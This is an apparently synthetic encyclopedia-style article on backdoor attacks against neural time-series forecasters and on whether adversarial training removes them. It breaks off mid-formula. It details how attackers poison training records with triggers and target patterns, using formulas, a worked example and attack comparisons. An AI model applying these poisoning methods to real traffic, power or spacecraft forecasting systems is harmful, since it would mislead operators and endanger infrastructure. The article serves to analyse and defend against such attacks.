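# Adversarial training as a defence against backdoor triggers in neural forecasting models

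## Forecasting models, backdoors and adversarial training

A neural forecasting model, or forecaster, is a neural network that predicts future measurements from past ones. Typical uses are traffic, weather, power equipment and spacecraft telemetry. A backdoor is a hidden association between an input pattern and an output, both chosen by an attacker, who plants it in the model during training. A backdoored forecaster performs about as well as a clean one on ordinary inputs, so routine accuracy checks do not expose it. Adversarial training fits a model on inputs that the developer has altered to cause the largest error, so that small input changes move the output less. Researchers developed it to protect models that nobody has tampered with from manipulated inputs, and whether it also weakens backdoors is a separate question.

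### How a forecaster learns from windows

The data for a multivariate forecaster form a table with one row per time step and one column per variable, or channel. A channel might be one traffic sensor or one temperature reading on a satellite. In *BACKTIME*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) presented what they believe to be the first backdoor attack on such models. One of their data sets came from 358 traffic sensors in California and has 26,208 time steps, one every five minutes for 91 days.

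A training example is a window, meaning a stretch of history and the future that follows it. That study uses 12 steps for each, so the model receives the last hour of readings from all the sensors, 4,296 numbers in total, and outputs the same number of values for the next hour. The developer makes more examples by sliding the window forward one step at a time, so steps 1 to 24 form the first window and steps 2 to 25 the second. The full series yields 26,185 windows if the developer holds nothing back for testing.

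Successive windows therefore overlap almost entirely. Except near the two ends of the series, every reading appears in 24 windows, 12 times as history and 12 times as future. If an attacker falsifies a stretch of readings, each one enters training 24 times, and some windows contain only part of the stretch. In *TIMEGUARD*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) give this overlap as one reason why backdoor defences built for classifiers transfer badly to forecasting.

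Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, often the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average distance between forecast and truth. If a model predicts speeds of 60, 58 and 55 and the true speeds are 62, 58 and 49, the errors are 2, 0 and 6 and the MAE is about 2.7, in the same unit as the speeds. For a whole window, the average covers all future steps and all channels. An MAE means little outside its own data set. Three neural forecasters that Lin and colleagues trained on untouched data had an average MAE of 17.27 on the 358-sensor traffic data and 1.25 on readings from electrical equipment, a difference that mostly reflects the units.

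### A planted response

Suppose a city uses a model that forecasts road speeds to time its traffic lights. An attacker who can edit the historical speed records picks some sensors and some moments. At each moment, the attacker writes a short fluctuation into four consecutive readings, which span twenty minutes, and replaces the next seven readings with a drop in speed. The fluctuation is the trigger, the drop is the target pattern, and a training window in which the attacker has inserted both is a poisoned window.

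The developer trains on these records without noticing anything wrong. A slump reliably follows the wiggle in the data, so the model learns that pattern along with the real ones about rush hours and weekends. The model forecasts normally when the wiggle is absent, but when the attacker feeds the wiggle into the live sensor stream months later, it predicts a jam on an open road.

The lengths in this example, four steps and seven, are the ones Lin and colleagues used, and their results show how well a backdoor planted this way can work. The clean error (MAE_C) is the ordinary forecast error on inputs without a trigger. The triggered error (MAE_P) is the distance between the forecast and the attacker's target pattern on inputs with the trigger, so a lower value means a stronger backdoor. On the 358-sensor data, the poisoned forecasters had an average clean error of 18.23, about one point worse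 than forecasters with clean training. Their triggered error was 17.52, so they followed the attacker's pattern about as closely as they followed real traffic. Clean forecasters missed the same pattern by 35.62 on inputs without a trigger.

Much of the evidence on backdoors comes from image classifiers, where attacks are simpler to score. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) defines the attack success rate as the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Forecasting studies instead report the distance between the forecast and the target pattern, because a forecast has no class and can partly match the pattern.

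An attack can delay the false forecast until some time after the trigger, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Immediate Activation*. The false forecast can also repeat the trigger itself instead of showing a jam or another fixed event, as in the backdoored spacecraft models that Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*.

### A perturbation that needs no planting

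An attacker with access to some live sensors can mislead the same forecaster even if its training data is sound and nobody has altered its parameters. The attacker works out which small changes to a particular hour's readings would raise the forecast error most, and applies them. *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training* (Liu, Zhang and Liu, 2023) gives the example that a small change to the traffic map can make a model predict congestion where there is none.

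Such a change is an adversarial perturbation. Write $x$ for the history in a window, $y$ for the future that really follows, $f_\theta$ for the forecaster with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss. The attacker looks for

$$x^{*} \in \arg\max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}(x,\varepsilon)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big), \qquad \mathcal{B}(x,\varepsilon)=\{x+\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}.$$

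Here $\delta$ is the change to the input, and the perturbation set contains all permitted changes. The budget $\varepsilon$ is the maximum size of a change, and the subscript $p$ specifies how size is measured. Under a common choice of $p$, no single reading can change by more than $\varepsilon$.

Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, attacked forecasts for 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area, again with 12 input steps and 12 output steps. Altering the readings of 10% of the sensors raised the MAE over the whole network from 1.98 to 6.13. The effect depends heavily on the data. On 207 Los Angeles sensors, the best attack raised the error only from 6.35 to 7.94. An attacker may not even have to alter the series whose forecast is the target. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*,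 distorted the forecast of one series by altering the past values of a few others.

The Bay Area attack increases the error without specifying the shape of the wrong forecast, whereas a backdoor attacker prepares the model to produce a specific false forecast.

### The two attacks side by side

In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards institute NIST classifies adversarial perturbations as "evasion" and backdoors as "poisoning", though it counts both as violations of a model's integrity (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning*).

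| | Backdoor | Adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | Before or during training, then usually again at forecast time | At forecast time only |
| What the attacker tampers with | Training data or model parameters, then usually the live input | The live input |
| Whether one pattern works on all inputs | Usually yes | Usually no: a new change for each input |
| How large the change may be | Whatever the attacker thinks will pass unnoticed | At most the budget ε |

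Most published comparisons concern classifiers, and "usually" in the table allows for some exceptions. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) contrasts the two attacks and notes that a backdoor attacker does not always have to alter the live input. Something that already occurs in the data can serve as the trigger. Kotowski and colleagues describe a spacecraft example in which an attacker who knows what a certain manoeuvre looks like in the telemetry could poison the model so that it forecasts the manoeuvre repeatedly.

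Papers comparing adversarial attacks with backdoors put most emphasis on whether one pattern works on every input. According to *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?* (2020), an adversarial attacker has to compute a separate perturbation for each sample, while a backdoor trigger stays the same for all of them. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) and *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) make the same distinction. It is less sharp in forecasting, where Lin and colleagues use a small network to compute a new trigger each time from the readings just before it. The spacecraft models, by contrast, each respond to a single fixed trigger that an attacker can add to any stretch of telemetry.

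*Blind Backdoors* treats universal adversarial perturbations, which are single changes that mislead an untampered model on many different inputs, as closely related to backdoors. On this view, both attacks add a feature to the input that the model associates with a certain output. The adversarial attacker has to find such a feature in the finished model, whereas the backdoor attacker puts one there. This similarity is the main reason to hope that a defence against perturbations might also help against triggers.

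Differences in trigger size weaken this hope, because studies mean quite different things by "small". The Bay Area attack allowed changes of up to 0.5 on a speed scale from 0 to 1, so a hacked sensor could be off by half the range. The paper calls these perturbations imperceptible, which seems an overstatement. Lin and colleagues kept their triggers within 0.2 standard deviations. A quantity that stays between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so on the same scale their limit would be at most 0.1, a fifth of the Bay Area limit.

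But the two limits measure different things. The trigger overwrites four readings, and its limit of 0.2 is relative to the last reading before them, not to the values it replaces. If traffic was changing fast, the trigger can alter the readings by more than 0.2. Some triggers, such as those in the spacecraft models, are large, with value ranges comparable to that of the signal.

### Adversarial training and the defender's position

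Adversarial training fits the model to the worst perturbation that the developer can find within the perturbation set for each training example:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}(x,\varepsilon)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big).$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem described above, which the developer now solves during training. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs. The method works well on traffic forecasters against the attack it was designed for. In the Bay Area experiments of Liu and colleagues, perturbing randomly chosen sensors raised the error of an undefended model from 2.03 to 6.15. After adversarial training, the error was only 2.54 under the same kind of attack, and the error on clean inputs rose slightly to 2.12. The test favoured the defence because training had used the same kind of perturbation, and it did not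 involve a backdoor.

How much the formula helps against a backdoor depends on the defender's situation. One kind of defender trains the model on data that may be poisoned, such as a transport agency that buys speed records from an outside supplier. This defender controls the training data and the training procedure, but Nguyen and colleagues realistically assume that it doesn't know the trigger, the target pattern, or which moments and channels the attacker chose. It can apply adversarial training from the start, but the $y$ in the formula comes from the records. In a poisoned window, $y$ contains the attacker's slump, so minimising the loss there trains the model towards the false forecast.

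The other kind of defender receives a finished model, perhaps from a contractor or from a cloud platform that did the training. Li and colleagues treat outside platforms and outside models as separate scenarios, but the defender's options are much the same in both, as long as the defender receives the model itself and not just access to its predictions. This defender can't change the original training but can still alter the model, for instance by training it further on a small set of clean data.

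The European Space Agency built its *Trojan Horse Hunt* competition around a case of this sort. Kotowski and colleagues gave participants 45 backdoored forecasters, a clean reference model and clean telemetry, but none of the poisoned data. They argue that real auditors often lack the poisoned data too, because they have limited permissions or because a subcontractor or the spacecraft itself trained the model. A defender with a finished model can train it further on clean data using the same min-max formula, and every $y$ is then genuine. However, the backdoor is already in the parameters, and there may not be enough clean data to remove it.

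*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, similarly sorts defences by whether they act before, during or after training, or only when the model is in use. Adversarial training could go under "during" or "after". There is little direct evidence from forecasting models. Nguyen and colleagues adapted thirteen existing defences to forecasting, in what they describe as the first systematic evaluation of its kind, but did not include adversarial training.

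Neither defender knows the trigger, so the inner maximisation looks for the perturbations that raise the loss most within a budget the defender picked. The attacker's trigger may not resemble those perturbations or even fall within the perturbation set. It is therefore unclear whether training against them removes the response that the attacker planted.

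## How a backdoor is planted in a forecasting model

Most backdoor attacks on forecasters follow a procedure Lin and colleagues introduced with BackTime. Later attacks changed the shape of the trigger, the timing of the false forecast and, in one case, who runs the training. These choices affect whether adversarial training could cover a trigger, since they determine how large it is, how many readings it alters and whether it stays the same from one input to the next.

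### Overwriting the record

The attacker picks some timestamps and a set of channels $S$. At each chosen timestamp $t$, the attacker overwrites the four steps before $t$ with a trigger $g$ and the seven steps from $t$ onwards with a target pattern $p$. Both are offsets from a baseline $b$, the last genuine reading before the trigger:

$$b = X[t-5,\,S], \qquad X[t-4:t,\,S] \leftarrow b + g, \qquad X[t:t+7,\,S] \leftarrow b + p.$$

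$X$ is the table of readings, and $X[t-4:t]$ is the four steps from $t-4$ to $t-1$. Every channel has its own baseline. The target pattern is also an offset, so the model learns to forecast a specific movement from the current level, whatever that level is.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A traffic sensor counts vehicles every five minutes, and its counts have a standard deviation of 100. The trigger's limit of 0.2 standard deviations is then 20 vehicles, and Lin and colleagues allow the target pattern twice as much, 40 vehicles. The attacker chooses step 13, when traffic is building up.

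| Step | Real count | Count after poisoning | What the attacker wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 200 | 200 | Nothing (baseline) |
| 9 | 204 | 215 | Trigger, +15 |
| 10 | 209 | 180 | Trigger, −20 |
| 11 | 216 | 218 | Trigger, +18 |
| 12 | 221 | 187 | Trigger, −13 |
| 13 | 226 | 210 | Target, +10 |
| 14 | 230 | 220 | Target, +20 |
| 15 | 237 | 230 | Target, +30 |
| 16 | 241 | 240 | Target, +40 |
| 17 | 246 | 230 | Target, +30 |
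| 18 | 250 | 220 | Target, +20 |
| 19 | 255 | 210 | Target, +10 |
| 20 | 259 | 259 | Nothing |

The target pattern rises and falls like a cone, as in Lin and colleagues' main experiments. The four trigger values sum to zero. BackTime encourages trigger values that sum to zero because such a trigger has to go up and down, which makes it look like ordinary sensor noise.

The trigger stays within 20 vehicles of the baseline but changes the count at step 12 by 34, because real traffic had risen by 21 since step 8. A defender who used the published limit of 0.2 standard deviations as the adversarial training budget would therefore exclude this trigger from the perturbation set.

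Because the windows overlap, 34 of them contain at least one of these falsified readings. Only the window whose forecast starts at step 13 has the whole trigger in its history and the whole target pattern in its future. The next six windows still have the whole trigger in their history, but each also has more of the target pattern there than the one before. When Lin and colleagues optimise their triggers, they ignore windows without a complete trigger and weight the others by the share of the target pattern that lies in the future, so the seven windows get weights of 1, 6/7, 5/7 and so on down to 1/7. The developer is unaware of this and trains on all 34 windows equally.

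The usual poisoning rates are 3% of timestamps and 30% of channels. Lin and colleagues train on 60% of their traffic data, about 15,700 steps from 358 sensors, so these rates come to roughly 470 timestamps and 107 sensors. The 3% figure understates the attack if it counts insertion points, as Liu and colleagues describe it in their later attack with delayed forecasts, because each insertion overwrites eleven steps. If no insertions overlapped, a third of the training readings on the attacked sensors would be false, or about a tenth of all training readings. The true share is probably lower, since the chosen timestamps are likely to cluster and make the insertions overlap. The attack also worked with 1.5% of timestamps. Attacking more channels made it more effective at first and then less effective, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the more complicated correlations the model has to learn.

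BackTime chooses which timestamps to poison by how badly a clean model forecasts them. To test this, Lin and colleagues sorted the timestamps of the traffic data into ten groups by forecast error. They poisoned one group at a time with a weak fixed trigger, which alternated between −0.05 and 0.05, and trained a new model each time. The backdoor worked best when they poisoned the groups with the highest errors. A plausible reason is that the ordinary patterns in the history predict little at those timestamps, so the model learns to rely on the trigger more easily.

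### Shaping the trigger

The simplest trigger is a set of random numbers that the attacker draws once, within the amplitude limit, and reuses everywhere. How well it works depends on the forecaster. On the 358-sensor data, Lin and colleagues found that FEDformer, which works partly on the frequencies in the series, learned a random trigger almost as well as BackTime's own. When triggered, its forecasts missed the target pattern by 15.70 with the random trigger and 14.05 with BackTime's, compared with 39.86 for a clean FEDformer. TimesNet, which looks for repeating periods, did not learn the random trigger, and its triggered error of 29.30 was slightly worse than the clean model's 28.63. The attacker also picked the moments at random in these runs, so BackTime's advantage does not come from the shape of its trigger alone.

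A fixed trigger can also be optimised. FreqBack, an attack on time-series classifiers, estimates which input frequencies a network reacts to most strongly and shapes the trigger accordingly. Nguyen and colleagues adapted the method to forecasting as FreqBack-TSF. They kept BackTime's procedure but replaced its trigger generator with a single set of trainable values, which they adjusted to follow the frequency estimates and to bring the forecast close to the target pattern. A penalty discourages large values. The resulting trigger is the same for every input, like those in the spacecraft models.

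BackTime uses a small network, the generator, to compute a new trigger for each moment. The generator first identifies which attacked channels move together over the long run, on the assumption that a trigger that works on one channel will also work on similar ones. It then takes the six steps before the trigger as input and outputs four values per channel. It can't use later readings because, in a live attack, the false values must be ready before the forecasting system receives the real ones.

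Lin and colleagues train this generator against a surrogate, their own stand-in for the victim's forecaster. They alternate between training the surrogate on the poisoned data and adjusting the generator to bring the surrogate's forecasts closer to the target pattern. At first the generator kept making its triggers larger, and penalising size did not control this well, so they added a function that enforces a hard limit. They suspect that forecasters learn large deviations more easily. If so, an attacker less worried about detection would choose larger triggers, which are harder to fit inside a perturbation set. The surrogate was a FEDformer, but the finished triggers also worked on the two other forecasters, with triggered errors of 17.68 and 20.83.

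It is unclear whether computing a new trigger each time helps the attacker much. Nguyen and colleagues ran all three attacks on the same traffic data and averaged the triggered error, which is lower for a stronger attack, over three forecasters. It was 17.77 for the random trigger, 14.68 for FreqBack-TSF and 14.20 for BackTime, so one well-chosen fixed pattern came within half a point of the input-dependent attack. On weather data the random trigger did slightly better than BackTime, with 14.99 against 15.91. In Lin and colleagues' own results on a second traffic data set, random triggers also did better than BackTime's on one model, a FEDformer, with a triggered error of 16.67 against 25.92.

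### Delayed and long-range forecasts

In BackTime, the false forecast starts immediately after the trigger and at the same time in every attacked channel. TDBA, published by Liu and colleagues in March 2026, removes both restrictions. The attacker chooses a delay for each channel and writes the target pattern that number of steps after the trigger. The generator receives the delay as an extra input, in the form of a smooth bump centred on the step where the target pattern should begin. The trigger's shape therefore comes to encode the delay. When Liu and colleagues removed this input, the triggered error of one forecaster rose from 16.94 to 30.64.

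The delays in Liu and colleagues' experiments are short because a seven-step pattern has to fit into a 12-step forecast. The pattern can start at most five steps late, which is 25 minutes on the traffic data. They motivate the attack with a scenario that includes a false jam near metro stations two and a half hours later, which would require a much longer forecast.

TDBA comes in two versions. One extends BackTime's generator, and the other works backwards from a given future to a history that would fit it. As described, the backward version takes the whole future window as input, including real readings that an attacker would not yet have in a live attack, so the first version is more realistic. On the 358-sensor data, the first version had an average triggered error of 17.21, against 22.04 for BackTime. This comparison is somewhat unfair to BackTime, because Liu and colleagues trained it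 with one delay for all channels but tested it with delays that differed between channels. A simpler method, which copies real readings that preceded something like the target pattern, had an error of 18.61. On electricity data, the first version of TDBA did slightly worse than BackTime, with an error of 2.90 against 2.74.

*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang et al., 2025) attacks long forecasts of 96 to 720 steps. A brief trigger has little influence on a forecast that far ahead, and thousands of clean steps can easily dilute the effect of a few poisoned windows. The trigger has 28 steps, split evenly between two channels, and is meant to falsify the forecast of one target channel. A small network estimates which channels influence that forecast most. The attacker places each half of the trigger where its channel correlates most strongly with the target channel, which can be up to 50 steps before the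 forecast begins. The trigger starts as a fragment of real data. The attacker alternates between improving it and training the model, and the trigger is fixed once training ends.

The choice of channels mattered most. On hourly data from an electricity transformer, the full attack had a triggered error of 0.312, averaged over three runs. The error rose to 0.589 with channels picked at random, and to 0.445 with both halves placed at the very end of the history, as BackTime does with its triggers. A model without a backdoor had an error of 0.781.

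At 720 steps the attack was weaker but still clearly had an effect. The triggered error was 0.505, compared with 0.960 for a clean model, and the clean error rose only from 0.493 to 0.508. The triggered errors cover the target channel's whole forecast, but the target pattern fills only slightly more than the first half, so part of each figure is ordinary forecast error on the real values that follow.

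### What adversarial training would have to cover

The table lists the properties of each trigger that matter for adversarial training. "SD" is the standard deviation of the data. The errors in the first four rows are averages over three forecasters on the 358-sensor traffic data, though Nguyen and colleagues used a different three. The errors in the last row come from a single forecaster predicting 96 steps of the transformer data. They are on a different scale, so they can be compared only with a clean model's errors in the same setting.

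| Attack | Limit on amplitude | Length in each channel | Channels with the trigger | Fixed or input-dependent | Clean error | Triggered error | Errors from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.2 SD from the baseline | 4 of 12 steps | 30% | Fixed | 17.63 | 17.77 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| FreqBack-TSF | Penalty on size, no stated maximum | 4 of 12 steps | 30% | Fixed | 17.58 | 14.68 | Nguyen and colleagues |
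| BackTime | 0.2 SD from the baseline | 4 of 12 steps | 30% | Depends on the six steps before it | 18.23 (clean model: 17.27) | 17.52 (clean model: 35.62) | Lin and colleagues |
| TDBA, first version | A fraction of each channel's SD | 4 of 12 steps | 30%, chosen anew each time | Depends on earlier readings and the delay | 18.32 | 17.21, at target positions only | Liu and colleagues |
| BadTime | Penalty outside the channel's past range | 14 of 96 steps | 2 of 7 | Fixed | 0.435 (clean model: 0.424) | 0.336 (clean model: 0.781) | Xiang and colleagues |

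The triggers differ most in amplitude. BackTime's trigger moves with the series because it starts from the latest genuine reading. By default, BadTime writes the same absolute values whatever the current level, and a penalty only discourages values outside the channel's past range. If the series is near the top of that range and the trigger near the bottom, the change to the input can approach the full range, which is many times BackTime's limit. A second penalty discourages sudden jumps, including the jump from the last reading before the trigger, but it is averaged over many windows and does not bound the change in any one of them.

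Such a trigger can still look ordinary. Xiang and colleagues ran two anomaly detectors on inputs with BadTime's trigger, and on most data sets the detectors did little better than guessing. As a check, they shifted the same readings by three standard deviations, and the detectors detected these shifts much more reliably. A trigger that looks normal may therefore still be far from the readings it replaced, and a perturbation set is defined only by distance from those readings.

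All of these triggers change only a small part of the input. BackTime's changes about 430 of the 4,296 readings in a traffic history, and BadTime's changes 28 of 672 in the transformer data. The standard perturbation set in the adversarial training formula allows every reading to change, but only slightly, so a trigger that changes a few readings a lot can fall outside the set even when its total change is modest.

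### Who runs the training

With BackTime and TDBA, the attacker needs to control only the training data. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker can read and edit the whole training set but doesn't know the victim's architecture, optimiser or settings. Nguyen and colleagues tested the random trigger and FreqBack-TSF under the same kind of data poisoning. In all these cases, the developer runs the training, so they could use adversarial training from the start.

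BadTime assumes a more powerful attacker. The victim sends its data, model architecture and training settings to an outside platform that the attacker controls. The attacker can change the data and the training procedure, but not the architecture, because the victim can inspect it.

This control lets BadTime's attacker edit each window separately, leaving other windows over the same hours untouched, whereas an edit to the shared record spreads to every window that includes it. By default the attacker poisons 10% of the windows, though Xiang and colleagues report that 1% is enough for an effective attack. The attacker also splits the training loss into three parts, for clean windows, for the target channel in poisoned windows and for the other channels in poisoned windows. Adjusting the weight of the second part can make training emphasise the backdoor however rare the poisoned windows are.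 When Xiang and colleagues used an ordinary loss instead, the triggered error rose from 0.312 to 0.561, compared with 0.750 for BackTime on the same data. Some of BadTime's advantage thus comes from powers that BackTime's attacker doesn't have.

The attacks also differ in how much access to the live inputs they require. At the usual rates, BackTime's attacker writes to about 107 traffic sensors at once for twenty minutes, which would be hard without access to the central data feed. BadTime's attacker needs two channels for 14 steps each, or 14 hours on the hourly data. Xiang and colleagues suggest tampering with a few smart meters or falsifying their readings in transit.

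The victim in BadTime can only repair the finished model before using it. Unlike a developer who bought poisoned records, it still holds its original, clean data. Retraining from scratch on that data would avoid the backdoor, but the victim outsourced the work to save computation. Xiang and colleagues therefore assume that it has enough computation to train the model further on only part of the data, between 5% and 50% in their experiments.

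## How adversarial training makes a forecaster less sensitive to its inputs

The developer alternates between the two parts of the min-max formula, searching for the worst perturbation of each window in a batch and then updating the model's parameters on the perturbed windows. The method comes from image classification, and to adapt it for forecasting, the developer mainly has to replace the classification loss with a forecast error, such as the mean squared or mean absolute error.

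### The search and the update

In ordinary training, a gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. The developer can compute the same kind of gradient for the input readings, and its sign gives the direction in which each reading would have to move to increase the error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every reading by the full budget in that direction, in a single step:

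$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big).$$

Suppose a forecaster continues the latest trend by doubling the last reading and subtracting the one before it. From speeds of 52 and 54, it predicts 56. If the true speed is 55, the forecast is 1 too high, and the error grows if the last reading rises or the earlier one falls. So FGSM, with a budget of 1 per reading, changes the readings to 51 and 55. The forecast becomes 59, and the error increases from 1 to 4.

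One step finds the worst perturbation here because the forecaster is linear. In a neural network the gradient changes as the readings move, so a single large step can miss. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient after each one and clips any change that exceeds the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) describe it in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, does the same from a random starting point within the budget:

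$$\delta^{(0)} \sim \text{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon), \qquad \delta^{(k+1)} = \operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(k)}),\,y)\big)\Big).$$

The whole training procedure is short:

```
for each batch of windows (x, y):
    δ ← random values between −ε and ε
    repeat K times:
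        g ← gradient of L(f(x + δ), y) with respect to δ
        δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)
    θ ← θ − learning rate · gradient of L(f(x + δ), y) with respect to θ
```

With one step, a start at zero and $\alpha = \varepsilon$, this becomes FGSM training.

The last line treats $\delta$ as a fixed number, although the worst perturbation depends on the parameters. Xu and Teng (2023), in *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, justify this with Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient at the worst perturbation. Strictly, the theorem applies only if the search finds the worst perturbation, which PGD doesn't guarantee. Xu and Teng use a network so small that an optimisation solver can find it exactly, but an exact search would be impractical for most forecasters.

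The training objective combines three losses. One is the ordinary loss on unaltered inputs, which helps preserve accuracy on them. The other two apply to the highest and lowest forecasts that an attacker could cause, since a numerical forecast can be too high or too low.

### Why the forecast moves less

For a linear forecaster, the effect of adversarial training can be written down exactly. If $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and each reading can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the largest absolute error an attacker can cause is

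$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} |w \cdot (x+\delta) + b - y| = |w \cdot x + b - y| + \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Adversarial training therefore minimises the ordinary error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights. The trend forecaster has weights of 2 and −1, so an attacker can add up to $3\varepsilon$ to its error. A forecaster that repeats the last reading has a single weight of 1. In the example, it predicts 54, which is also off by 1, but when $\varepsilon = 1$ its worst error is 2, compared with 4 for the trend forecaster. Adversarial training leads towards this forecaster because it is less sensitive to its inputs.

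A neural network behaves roughly like a linear function for small changes around a given input window. Each reading has a slope, which is how much the output changes per unit change in that reading, and adversarial training reduces these slopes. Many tiny slopes can have a large effect because their contributions add up across all the readings. If one output of the 358-sensor traffic forecaster had an average slope of only 0.01 across the 4,296 readings in its history, changing every reading by 1 could move that output by about 43.

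Experiments on wind power are consistent with this. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) compared a convolutional network, which forecast wind power for all of Germany from hourly maps of predicted wind speed, with a recurrent network (an LSTM), which forecast the output of a single wind farm from a few short series. The convolutional network used five maps of 8,500 cells each, or 42,500 numbers, for every forecast value. In both cases the attack could change each wind speed by at most 0.15 standard deviations, or about 0.5 metres per second.

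The PGD attack raised the convolutional network's error from 5.24% of installed capacity to 46.18%. After adversarial training, the error under attack was 7.77%. Adversarial training had less room to improve the LSTM, because the attack raised its error only from 12.90% to 15.30%. Training reduced the LSTM's error under attack to 14.99%. Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the difference between the models, but the experiment can't confirm this because the models also differ in architecture and data.

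Random noise of the same size hardly affected either model. Even when the attacker tried 100 random perturbations and kept the most damaging one, the convolutional network's error stayed at about 5.2%. Training on random noise is therefore a poor substitute for training on perturbations found with a gradient.

### Attacks that aim at a particular forecast

The Heinrich study also tested an attacker with the same aim as a backdoor attacker, namely a specific false forecast. For this targeted version of PGD, the attacker chooses a pattern $y_{\text{adv}}$ and moves the readings to reduce the distance between the forecast and the pattern:

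$$\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{B}(0,\varepsilon)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big).$$

Heinrich and colleagues used four patterns: rising, falling, constant and zigzag. They measured the forecast's distance from the pattern before the attack, $d_0$, and after it, $d_1$. The score is $\exp(1 - d_0/d_1)$, capped at 1, so 1 means the forecast came no closer to the pattern and 0 means it reached the pattern.

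The ordinary convolutional network scored between 0.00 and 0.04 on average, where a higher score means more resistance to attack. After adversarial training it scored between 0.85 and 0.90, although the training used only untargeted perturbations. At a score of 0.85, an attack moves the forecast about 14% of the way to the attacker's target pattern. Less specific attacks were more effective, and the adversarially trained network scored 0.54 when the attacker only wanted the forecast to fall within a medium range of wind power. Some individual targeted attacks also still succeeded.

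Adversarial training can thus make it much harder to steer a forecaster towards a chosen pattern, even one the developer doesn't know. However, nobody had trained these models to produce the pattern, so the results don't show whether adversarial training would remove a planted response.

### Which changes to guard against

The perturbation set determines which kind of sensitivity the training reduces. The table shows, for each perturbation set, how far a perturbation of size 1 can move the forecasts of the two simple forecasters in the earlier example.

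| Permitted change | Trend forecaster | Last-value forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Each reading by up to 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total energy (root of the summed squares) up to 1 | 2.24 | 1 |
| Only one reading, by up to 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All readings by the same amount, up to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Shifting all readings by the same amount is the smoothest possible change. The two forecasters are equally sensitive to it, so a developer who trained only against such shifts would have no reason to prefer the last-value forecaster. Such training would leave the trend forecaster just as vulnerable to a jagged perturbation.

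Changes in timing don't fit well into any of these sets. If the data arrive one step late, the trend forecaster receives 50 and 52 instead of 52 and 54. Both readings are off by 2, which exceeds a limit of 1 per reading, even though the series keeps its shape. Researchers have attacked time-series classifiers with smooth perturbations and time warps, and have trained classifiers on them, but apparently haven't done the same with forecasters.

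Adversarial training for forecasters usually limits how much each reading can change, as Heinrich and colleagues did. Some studies also limit the number of channels that can change, which suits an attacker who controls only a few sensors. It then matters which channels are perturbed. In their 2023 traffic study, Liu and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training had limitations against dynamic attacks. They used reinforcement learning to select the sensors whose perturbation would raise the training loss most.

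Limits on the total energy of a perturbation have been used more in theory. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, analysed a simplified forecaster whose outputs are a linear function of its inputs, $\hat{y} = Hx$. An attacker limited to a total energy of 1 can move the forecast by at most the largest singular value of $H$. The forecaster feeds its own predictions back in, and if this feedback is unstable, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the forecast, so long forecasts may need protection more than short ones.

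Other perturbation sets have no numerical limit on size. In Xu and Teng's load forecasting model, the attacker blocks up to six weather features, such as temperature or humidity, and the operator fills the gaps with zeros or averages. For their main experiments, Anand and Pappas permitted any perturbation that an anomaly detector did not flag. They argue that real attackers worry more about detection than about an arbitrary limit. Such a set could in principle include large but ordinary-looking triggers like BadTime's.

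All of these sets normally apply to each window separately, which creates a problem specific to time series. Windows overlap, so the search may raise a reading in one window and lower the same reading in the next. Su and colleagues point out that a real attacker can't do this, since each reading has only one value in the record. They therefore compute a single perturbation per timestamp by combining the gradients from all windows that contain it. Training on separate perturbations still covers perturbations that are consistent across windows, since these lie within every window's set. But it also guards against combinations that could never occur, which may reduce accuracy unnecessarily.

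### Altering other series to spoil a forecast

In *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Liu and colleagues illustrate the attack with an attacker who tries to distort the forecast for one stock by trading in others to move their prices.

The attack targeted DeepVAR, a model that forecasts ten series together and outputs a probability distribution instead of a single value. The probabilistic output requires two changes to the algorithm. First, the training loss becomes the negative log-likelihood, which is large when the model gave the actual future a low probability. Second, the search for a perturbation needs a gradient through a random forecast. The usual solution is to write each sampled forecast as fixed random noise that the model scales and shifts, so that the gradient can pass through those operations.

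The attacker picks a property of the forecast, $\chi(z)$, and a false value for it, $t_{\text{adv}}$, and solves

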